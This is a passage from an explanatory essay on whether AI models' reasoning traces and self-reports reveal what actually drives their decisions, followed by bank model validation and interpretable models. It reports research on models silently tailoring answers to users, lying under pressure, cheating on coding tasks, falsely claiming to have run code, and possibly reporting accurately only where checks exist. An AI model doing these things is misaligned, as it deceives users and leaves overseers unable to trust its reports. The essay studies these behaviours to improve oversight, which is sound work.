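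They gave 15 open models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a call to a software tool. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, all large models from 2026.

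Gema and colleagues counted only traces that contained a stated intention to tailor the answer. A mention of the evidence was not enough, because a trace can include the fact that the user is a conservative without including any decision to act on it. Suppose 50 out of 100 answers match the user's preference, and 20 of those 50 have traces that include the decision to tailor. Then 40% of the matching answers have a recorded decision, and the other 30 match without one.

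All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the preference came in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it more often when given plain summaries than when given raw material. A reader of traces should therefore expect the most omissions when software retrieves emails and statements, which is how most evidence reaches the lender's model.

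These figures probably include some false alarms. Each question appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the evidence and took a side would match the user about half the time. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention tailoring would be accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm position without evidence, but they could not show that the preference caused each matching answer. Models followed raw material from tools least often, so chance matches may also account for part of the differences.

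Asking for better records had mixed results. Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left more unrecorded when the preference came in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

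Gema and colleagues then used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot answers that followed a preference. Its score was how often it rated an answer that followed a preference as more suspicious than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With both the trace and the answer, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the trace improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. The traces improved GPT-4o-mini's score slightly more, but it still did worse overall.

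OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning overseers could learn less from reading it.

### Why the two kinds of test give different verdicts

Explanations that help prediction can still leave out an important influence. Suppose the lender's model bases most decisions on debts and missed payments, but refuses anyone whose file contains a branch manager's note advising refusal. Its explanations mention the debts and missed payments but never the note. If only 3 files in 100 contain a note, someone relying on the explanations could predict nearly all the other decisions correctly, and the NSG would be high. But if a researcher added a note to files that the model would otherwise approve, every decision would change and the mention rate would be zero.

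A trace can also mention an influence without helping much to predict the model's other answers. For example, "the user suggested B, so I'll choose B" is little help in predicting how the model answers when nobody makes a suggestion. An auditor who suspects a particular influence, such as the manager's note, should add it to the input and check whether the trace mentions it. To find out how well the explanations describe the model's ordinary decisions, the auditor should test whether they help predict those decisions.

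Mayne and colleagues argue that planted hints are becoming less useful because the strongest models increasingly resist them. If a model never follows a hint, researchers can't measure how often it mentions the hints it follows. This is a fair objection to tests that plant wrong answers to factual questions, though in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 still followed enough suggestions to show that it seldom credited them. The objection applies less to questions of opinion, which have no correct answer for the model to fall back on.

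Researchers also disagree about what it proves when a trace doesn't mention a hint the model was given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B first and find a good argument for it. The trace would then contain the argument that settled the answer, but not the reason the model looked at B first. That may be enough for a student checking the argument, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether a manager's note affected the decision.

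Neither kind of test covers a model that is trying to mislead its overseers. Mayne and colleagues used cases in which models had no clear reason to misreport, and they leave open whether good results in those cases would carry over to a model that does have a reason.

### A correct method that the model did not use

An explanation can describe a method that always gives the model's answer and still be wrong about how the model got it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59 and answered 95. When asked how it got there, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

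The researchers traced a different method inside the model. One set of calculations estimated that the total was near 92. Another, running in parallel, used something like a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined these results to get 95. The researchers found the same internal steps when the conversation included the request for an explanation.

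To trace these steps, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "the sum ends in 5". They then checked their findings by changing features in the original model. In one check, the model had to work out the year in a journal citation, 1995, from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

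Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match its internal calculations because it learns to explain and to add separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learns to add through whatever internal calculations training produces. Most people who explain addition in writing describe carrying the 1, so the mismatch isn't necessarily evidence of concealment.

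A prediction test could easily miss this. Someone who believed the explanation would use the school method to predict the model's answer to 47 + 38, and would be right whenever the model added correctly. That may be good enough for a user who only needs the total, but an engineer who wants to know when the model will make mistakes needs to know the method it actually uses.

Tracing is not yet a practical way to check every explanation in a log. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it revealed a small fraction of what the model was doing. Adding two numbers is also far simpler than judging an applicant's file.

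## Training models to report their weights

A developer can try to train a model to report its weights more accurately. This training requires examples of correct reports, but nobody knows the true weights in a model like the lender's. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making up weights and training models to use them.

### Weights that common sense can't predict

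The researchers made up 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each shopper's options differ on five fixed attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for the condos. The researchers drew each shopper's five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might want a small condo with low ceilings. The shopper picks the option with the higher weighted sum, with the attributes rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable.

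The researchers generated 50 choices per shopper, 5,000 in all, and used them to fine-tune (further train) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The training examples included the options and the choices but not the weights.

To find out which weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each shopper and fitted a regression like Freedman and Toni's to those choices. The weights revealed by the choices correlated with the invented ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice without stating it and to rate how heavily they weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. They averaged ten answers per shopper and compared them with the revealed weights.

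| Correlation of reported with revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented weights, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Invented weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented weights, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

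A model could report its weights accurately without any knowledge of itself, but the design blocks the most obvious ways of doing so. Common sense doesn't help a model guess the weights, because they were random, and Macbeth was as likely to dislike space as to want it. The models also couldn't infer their weights from their choices, since no conversation contained both a choice and a report. But the training hadn't fully replaced the models' original preferences, so reports based on common sense might have matched what remained of them. To test this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had the same common sense. Their reports, shown in the first row of the table, hardly matched the trained models' weights.

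To train the models to report their weights, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct answers for 50 of the shoppers, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. They used the invented weights as the correct answers because the revealed weights might still reflect some common sense, which the models would then learn to report. A model that reproduced the invented weights exactly would therefore score only 0.84 or 0.87 against its revealed weights, so the scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are better than they seem.

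The last two rows cover 100 new shoppers who were not in the training. The models chose for them based on their own ideas of what each would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. The improvement shows that the training also helped the models report weights the researchers had not planted. However, the models' weights for these shoppers weren't random, so common sense could again produce both the choices and the reports.

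Part of the gain may also come from learning how to use the scale. The model has to rate how heavily it weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100, but the question doesn't explain that a negative number means "less is better". A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might reasonably answer 70 for noise, even though the regression gives noise a negative weight. Examples of correct reports would correct this and raise the correlation, even if the model had learned nothing new about itself.

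### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves unexplained

The square of 0.7 is 0.49, so reports with this correlation account for about half of the variation in the revealed weights. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100. Guessing zero every time would give a typical error of 58 points, and making the best use of the reports would only reduce it to 41.

The order of the attributes is also uncertain. If reported and revealed weights both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means that about one pair of attributes in four is in the wrong order, compared with one in three at 0.5. Many of these pairs would have nearly equal weights, but a lender relying on such reports would sometimes say that debts counted more than missed payments when the opposite was true. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the weights are the right size, so a model that reported every weight at half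 its true value would score a perfect 1.

Some of the shortfall arises because the revealed weights are only estimates from a limited number of choices. People choosing homes scored 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies by Morris and colleagues, so the trained models were not far below them.

Both models date from 2024, and there is less evidence from newer ones. Atkinson and colleagues' work on Qwen3 models comes closest to a replication, but common sense may explain its results. Random weights are the most valuable part of Plunkett's design, and a replication with current models would need to keep them.

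### A stored description or a look inside

Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models both a habit of choosing small condos and a description of Macbeth as someone who likes them. When asked, a model could repeat the description without drawing on the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the input but make the same point about stored self-knowledge.

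The source of an accurate report may matter to an auditor because a stored description can go out of date. If the lender retrains its model on new loans and the model's choices change, it might still give the old description. In one experiment in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers while its behaviour was changing, and deliberately made some of the training explanations wrong. When at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, its own explanations matched that behaviour better than they matched the original model's. At 60% or less, they matched neither well. Trained reports can therefore keep up with a changing model even when some of the training explanations are wrong, although the 70% threshold comes from one small model on one task.

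### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised a test for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. They train model A to answer questions about its own behaviour, and train model B on the same questions and answers. Then they ask both models new questions about A. Because both were trained on the same data, a better score for A suggests that it is using information the data doesn't contain.

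The questions were about simple features of a reply the model had not yet given, such as its second character or whether it would choose the more profitable option. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself on unfamiliar sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

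This kind of access may be quite limited. Binder and colleagues point out that a model asked for the second character of its reply could work out the reply internally and then read off that character. Such access would tell the lender that the model will refuse an applicant, which the lender can learn by running the model, but not why. The models also failed on questions about long replies, such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that two models with different training may differ in ways that give one an advantage at predicting itself without introspection.

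### The null result from CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the test on a much wider range of behaviour. They built CHIVE, an automated system that finds surprising replies to ordinary prompts and investigates what caused them. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks something unexpected in the replies, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

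In one case, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the investigator renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. The names had evidently misled the model. An investigation typically costs one or two dollars.

Each investigation supplies yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Would renaming the variables have changed your description?" The answer is yes if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained a separate copy of each model on the same number of questions about the other model. Neither model answered questions about itself more accurately than the other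 model did. All four trained models matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

The apparent conflict with Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's own explanations helped predictors slightly more than borrowed ones did, may come from how familiar the outsiders were with the model. The borrowed explanations came from models with no special training on the model in question, whereas Karvonen's outsiders had studied thousands of examples of its behaviour. If an outsider mainly lacks familiarity, which it can acquire, the advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured would be real but wouldn't require insight into the model's inner workings that no outsider could match.

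*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the null result. Karvonen and colleagues report that it found a self-advantage earlier with the same pair of models, on the narrower question of whether removing a hint would change an answer. They aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need far more training on varied questions before any private information adds to what it can learn from the examples.

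### Teaching models to describe their activations

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text. They fed the pattern of activations for one feature into the model in place of a word and asked what kinds of text would activate that feature. Existing software had already labelled many features by searching for the description that best predicts where each one is active, and they used these labels as the correct answers.

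The table shows how well several models described features of Llama-3.1-8B after this training. The middle column is another model's rating of how closely the descriptions matched the labels. The last column shows how well descriptions of complete activations, which did not appear in the training, predicted where similar activations occur.

| Model giving the description | Unseen features, out of 100 | Complete activations, correlation × 100 |
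|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, describing itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No model: copy the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of privileged access, because the model described itself better than a larger model and an unrelated one did. But closely related models described it about equally well, so similarity to the model seems to matter more than being the model. A lender could therefore have a closely related model write the reports and leave the model that makes the decisions unchanged.

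*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* achieves something similar with an add-on of a few thousand numbers. When a model answers a multi-step question without showing its reasoning, the add-on can often recover an intermediate fact that does not appear in the answer. This could help an auditor check a written explanation against the steps the model took.

Singh and colleagues show why a model's correct statement about its activations doesn't prove that it inspected them. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models had learned to sort sentences into two groups defined by the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the words of the sentences did at least as well. When they defined the groups by an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to meaning, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always naming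 the larger group, which suggests that the models in the earlier experiment had probably been sorting by meaning.

Descriptions of activations are also a weak record of weights because they seldom identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma-3-27B's activations and asked it to predict the results of CHIVE's edits. Its score was how often it rated an edit that mattered above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool describes activations in prose, and its output stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour. The lender might learn from such a tool that "missed payment" was active when the model wrote its refusal, but it could have been active even if the missed payment had no effect on the decision.

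### Observers and confessions

Another approach is to reward a model for accurate answers about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to the usual roles of user and assistant. It runs on the same parameters as the assistant but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers first trained it to predict what the assistant was about to do, and to work out hidden instructions from the assistant's replies, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In a later stage, the observer reasoned in writing before estimating how likely a behaviour would be after an edit to the prompt, and training penalised it by

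(stated probability − measured rate)²

If the model reports 80% and the behaviour occurs in 60% of runs, the penalty is 0.04 (the square of the 0.2 difference), so the model does best by reporting its honest estimate.

The researchers tested the observer on Qwen3.6-27B in situations that the training hadn't covered. These included changing a moral judgement to please the user, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code. The scores work like those for CHIVE's edits. For this comparison, the researchers ran the methods without reasoning before the answer.

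| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer that shares the assistant's parameters | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training given to the assistant, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General training in honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the conversation, without this training | 0.828 |
| Model trained to interpret the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
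| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The gap between the first and last rows is the strongest recent evidence for privileged access. It probably exaggerates the effect, because the two trained outsiders did much worse than an outside model without that training, so something other than a lack of inside information must have lowered their scores. The observer led the untrained outsider by 0.079, but the lead disappeared when both reasoned before answering (0.823 against 0.822). The study covers one assistant, and its test of cheating has only 40 cases.

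Training the observer also improved the assistant's own reports, which may be the more practical finding. The assistant's answers to direct questions scored 0.892 after the training, up from 0.776. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's answers to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to behave in ways the observer misses.

In OpenAI's "confessions", the model writes an account of its own faults after its answer, and training rewards the honesty of that account separately from the quality of the answer. Admitting to a shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This removes an incentive to hide faults, but it doesn't give the model information it lacks, so a confession can be honest and still wrong. Confessions also cover only misbehaviour, not weights in general. If the lender's model gives missed payments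 three times the weight the lender would want, it may have broken no instruction and so have no misbehaviour to report.

### Training on questions that already have answers

All these methods need answers that someone can check, but a lender that can check an answer needs the model's report less. It can delete a missed payment from an application and run it again to see whether the decision changes. Reports would be most valuable where no such test exists, for example on whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved better as a result without mentioning it.

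The case for training anyway is that accuracy might carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Karvonen and colleagues accept that good results on their test have no direct use, since anyone with access to the model could run the edits instead. They argue the test is still a useful stand-in, because success would give some reason to trust a method elsewhere, and failure would be a bad sign for harder cases.

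There is some evidence that training on CHIVE's questions carries over to tasks it did not target. Models became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answers, although the training had not targeted hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported being influenced by a user's opinion in every case, whether or not it had been. Afterwards it reported this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. For hints in multiple-choice questions, it still reported an influence in 53% of the cases where there was none. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B instead missed most of the real influences. Training raised the share it recognised from 0% to 11% for user opinions and from 19% to 45% for hints.

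Carry-over was weaker for open-ended explanations, where the model has to name the cause itself. Auditors would most like to have these reports because they could reveal an influence nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the written findings of CHIVE's investigations, then gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

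The lender would also need the training not to change its model's decisions. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's ordinary replies. The penalty kept the model's behaviour almost unchanged but did not make its predictions about itself more accurate.

Every test so far of whether accurate reporting carries over to new questions has used questions where researchers could check the reports, since they couldn't have scored them otherwise. Accuracy is less likely to carry over to questions nobody can check, particularly if a model has a reason to mislead. Such a model could learn to report accurately only where a check is possible and mislead everywhere else, and it would score the same on these tests as an honest model.

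## Using the record to validate a model

A model could report its weights perfectly and still have the wrong weights. If the lender's model correctly reports that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 30 points, the lender still has to find out whether borrowers with missed payments default often enough to justify that. Banks call this model validation, and they were doing it long before they used language models.

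### What bank regulators expect

From 2011, American banks followed guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve had issued as a letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validators evaluate whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. For the lender's scorecard, that involves four jobs:

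- Checking that the method suits the purpose. A scorecard that predicts defaults in the first year may be useless for pricing a ten-year loan.
- Checking that the data are accurate and relevant. Loans to salaried employees say little about the self-employed.
- Checking that the results hold on new cases. If developers derived the points from loans made up to 2024, a validator can try them on loans from 2025.
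- Watching performance over time, because products, customers and markets change.

Some validation doesn't require knowing the weights. Suppose the lender expects that, at a score of 60, 10 borrowers will repay for each one who defaults. Among 1,100 borrowers with that score, about 100 should default. If 170 do, something is wrong, and the lender can discover this from the logged scores and its repayment records alone.

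Weights matter more for the first job, which the regulators call conceptual soundness. The regulators accept that examining the theoretical construction of some models may be impractical, and suggest using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others instead. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed.

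The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents, so it covers the lender's scorecard but not its language model. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

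In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". This framework doesn't create new requirements either. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that conventional validation may not be enough for a model that gives varying answers, changes often or belongs to another company. For example, a bank might validate the lender's version 4.2 thoroughly but be running a different version a month later.

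The framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. One factor is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). For example, real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. Human review counts for little if the reviewer only clicks a button, so an examiner would probably give little weight to the loan officer's 73-second review.

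### Asthma in the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes why the project still decided not to use the networks on patients.

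Another program in the project learned readable rules from the records. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) points out in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

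The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

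Testing on new cases probably wouldn't have caught the fault. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so the dangerous model, which treated asthma as protective, would tend to predict their deaths more accurately than a corrected model would.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model:

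ln(odds of death) = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each g does the same for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or a random forest (0.846), an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

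The asthma pattern appeared again. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value) and a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The asthma term lowers the sum to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%. If doctors change the term to +0.3, the risk becomes 13%. A hospital that admitted everyone above 9% would send this patient home under the original model but admit them under the edited one.

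Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but recommended investigating further before changing the model. They couldn't confirm this from the curves alone, because a condition that really protected people would produce the same curve. The asthma weight looked wrong only to readers who knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, and they could explain it only if they also knew how hospitals treated such patients.

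An edited weight reflects the editor's judgement rather than an estimate from data. If doctors raise the asthma term to +0.3, an auditor who finds that number years later needs a record of who changed it and why.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model, with its original weight, good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, and asthma patients normally get intensive care. The same record of weights could therefore support using the model for insurance and rule out using it unedited for treatment decisions.

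### A zero weight and a stand-in

Suppose the lender's scorecard gives ethnic group a weight of zero and adds 20 points for anyone who lives in the north of the city. If 80% of one group and 20% of another live in the north, the first group averages 12 points more from this input alone. A log of contributions would accurately show zero for ethnic group in every case. Location here is what researchers call a proxy, an input that stands in for another.

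People in the north might repay more often whatever their group, so the gap doesn't prove that the district is only a proxy. The lender can test this by refitting the scorecard with ethnic group included, purely as a check. If the 20 points for the district shrink to 5, most of its weight came from standing in for ethnic group. The lender needs to know applicants' groups to run this check, but American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about them outside mortgage lending.

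Proxies are harder to find in a language model because they may not be listed as inputs. A model that reads an applicant's letters can pick up clues to their background from names, spelling or the branch they use. Deleting a sensitive input might not help much. In the pneumonia data, wheezing and chronic lung disease were separate inputs, so a model retrained without asthma could have transferred some of asthma's effect to them.

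### Accurate weights on wrong data

In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients were recorded with a heart rate of zero. Hospitals had entered zero when nobody had measured the heart rate or when staff assumed the patient was normal. The records contained no values between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the heart-rate curve looked strange. The model had learned the data accurately, but the data gave it no basis for assessing a patient with a recorded heart rate of 75.

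An error in one person's file does not produce a strange curve. If the applicant's bank recorded a payment as missed when it had arrived on time, a weight of −30 for a missed payment can be sensible and its contribution correctly calculated, but the refusal is still a mistake. A list of contributions helps in this case only by showing the applicant which fact to dispute.

Lenders have their own version of the asthma problem. They normally learn whether someone repays only if they approved the loan. Suppose loan officers used to approve applicants with several missed payments only when a wealthy relative guaranteed the debt. Most of those loans would have been repaid, and a model trained without data on the guarantees would learn that missed payments hardly matter. A retired loan officer might spot the reason at once, even if a data scientist reading the weights did not.

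### Equal accuracy from different weights

Many different models can fit the same data, even when the data are good. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed. Fifty image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs but varied much more in accuracy on blurred or otherwise degraded ones. Models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

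The weights in the lender's log belong to one of many models it might have ended up with. If ten training runs produce equally accurate models whose weights for the missed payment range from −10 to −30, the data haven't determined the weight, and the lender can't defend −30 by pointing to its test results. Because the log covers only the model in use, a validator can find this out only by training the model several times and comparing the runs on cases that matter, such as self-employed applicants.

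Similarly, an explanation of one decision may not hold for another. The neural-network unit that computed a penalty counted a missed payment only when debts were high enough, so "the missed payment raised the penalty" could be true of one person and false of another. GPT-5.2's principle about self-driving cars also failed to hold when researchers swapped the genders.

A validator who checks an explanation against one case learns very little. If an explanation fails in 1 case out of 20, checking one random case has a 5% chance of exposing the failure, while checking 60 has a 95% chance. The cases also have to be representative, because checking 60 applicants with high debts would never expose a failure that occurs only among other applicants.

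### What people do with visible weights

All of this assumes that someone can read the record and notice what is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested that assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, with either two inputs or eight, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same whether or not the formula was visible.

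People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at working out what the model would predict, but worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For example, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added the usual amount for each bathroom. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to take in. When they pointed out the unusual combination of rooms in a further experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula shrank. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore be more useful to a loan officer than a full list of weights.

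Professionals make similar mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore a model of people's incomes using either a readable model's charts or SHAP values, then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing some ages with the average, 38, which left a spike in the age chart. One data scientist saw the spike, did not know why it was there, and accepted it because the chart showed it. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts meant, and many trusted them too much.

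Doctors were better at reading a model's charts than at deciding what to do about them. For *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues trained the same kind of model Caruana had used, this time to predict deaths in intensive care. They showed 12 doctors eight of its charts, half of which contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the charts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mostly felt certain they understood the charts.

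The doctors also had to say whether each chart should stay in the model, and their agreement was only 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, some doctors kept most charts and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only charts that matched what they knew. Twelve doctors from one department is a small sample, but the result raises doubts about relying on a panel of experts to repair a readable model. The panel would first have to agree on how much contrary evidence justifies deleting a chart.

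Prose from language models seems to be even more persuasive. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search. The explanations saved time and led to similar accuracy overall, but people relied on them too much when they were wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made 308 participants rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation had visible inconsistencies.

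These participants were checking facts, not auditing a lender's decisions. Still, before the lender assumes that showing loan officers its explanations will improve their reviews, it should test them on officers using cases that include some wrong decisions.

### The argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret, rather than try to explain opaque ones. She points out that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data have columns with clear meanings, such as age or income.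 Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so she expects at least one of them to be interpretable.

What D'Amour and colleagues present as a danger therefore supports Rudin's case. The medical results support it too. Besides the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its AUC was 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for the best opaque model they tried.

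But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the handful that mattered most for one patient, but nobody could sensibly review them all. Hegselmann and colleagues faced the same problem. With 714 inputs, their readable model matched the best neural network (0.872 against 0.870). Cutting it to 68 charts that doctors could review lowered its score to 0.850. Some of the remaining charts overlapped because a patient's total score on a coma scale and its separate parts each had their own chart, so a doctor had to consider them together.

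Rudin's argument is also weakest for text. A scorecard can't process an employer's letter directly, and one based on a language model's ratings of the letter still depends on an opaque model. The argument is hard to rebut for the application form alone, because the form has only a few columns with plain meanings. A lender that uses an opaque model for the form ought to show that the model predicts better than a good scorecard.

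### The argument for testing instead

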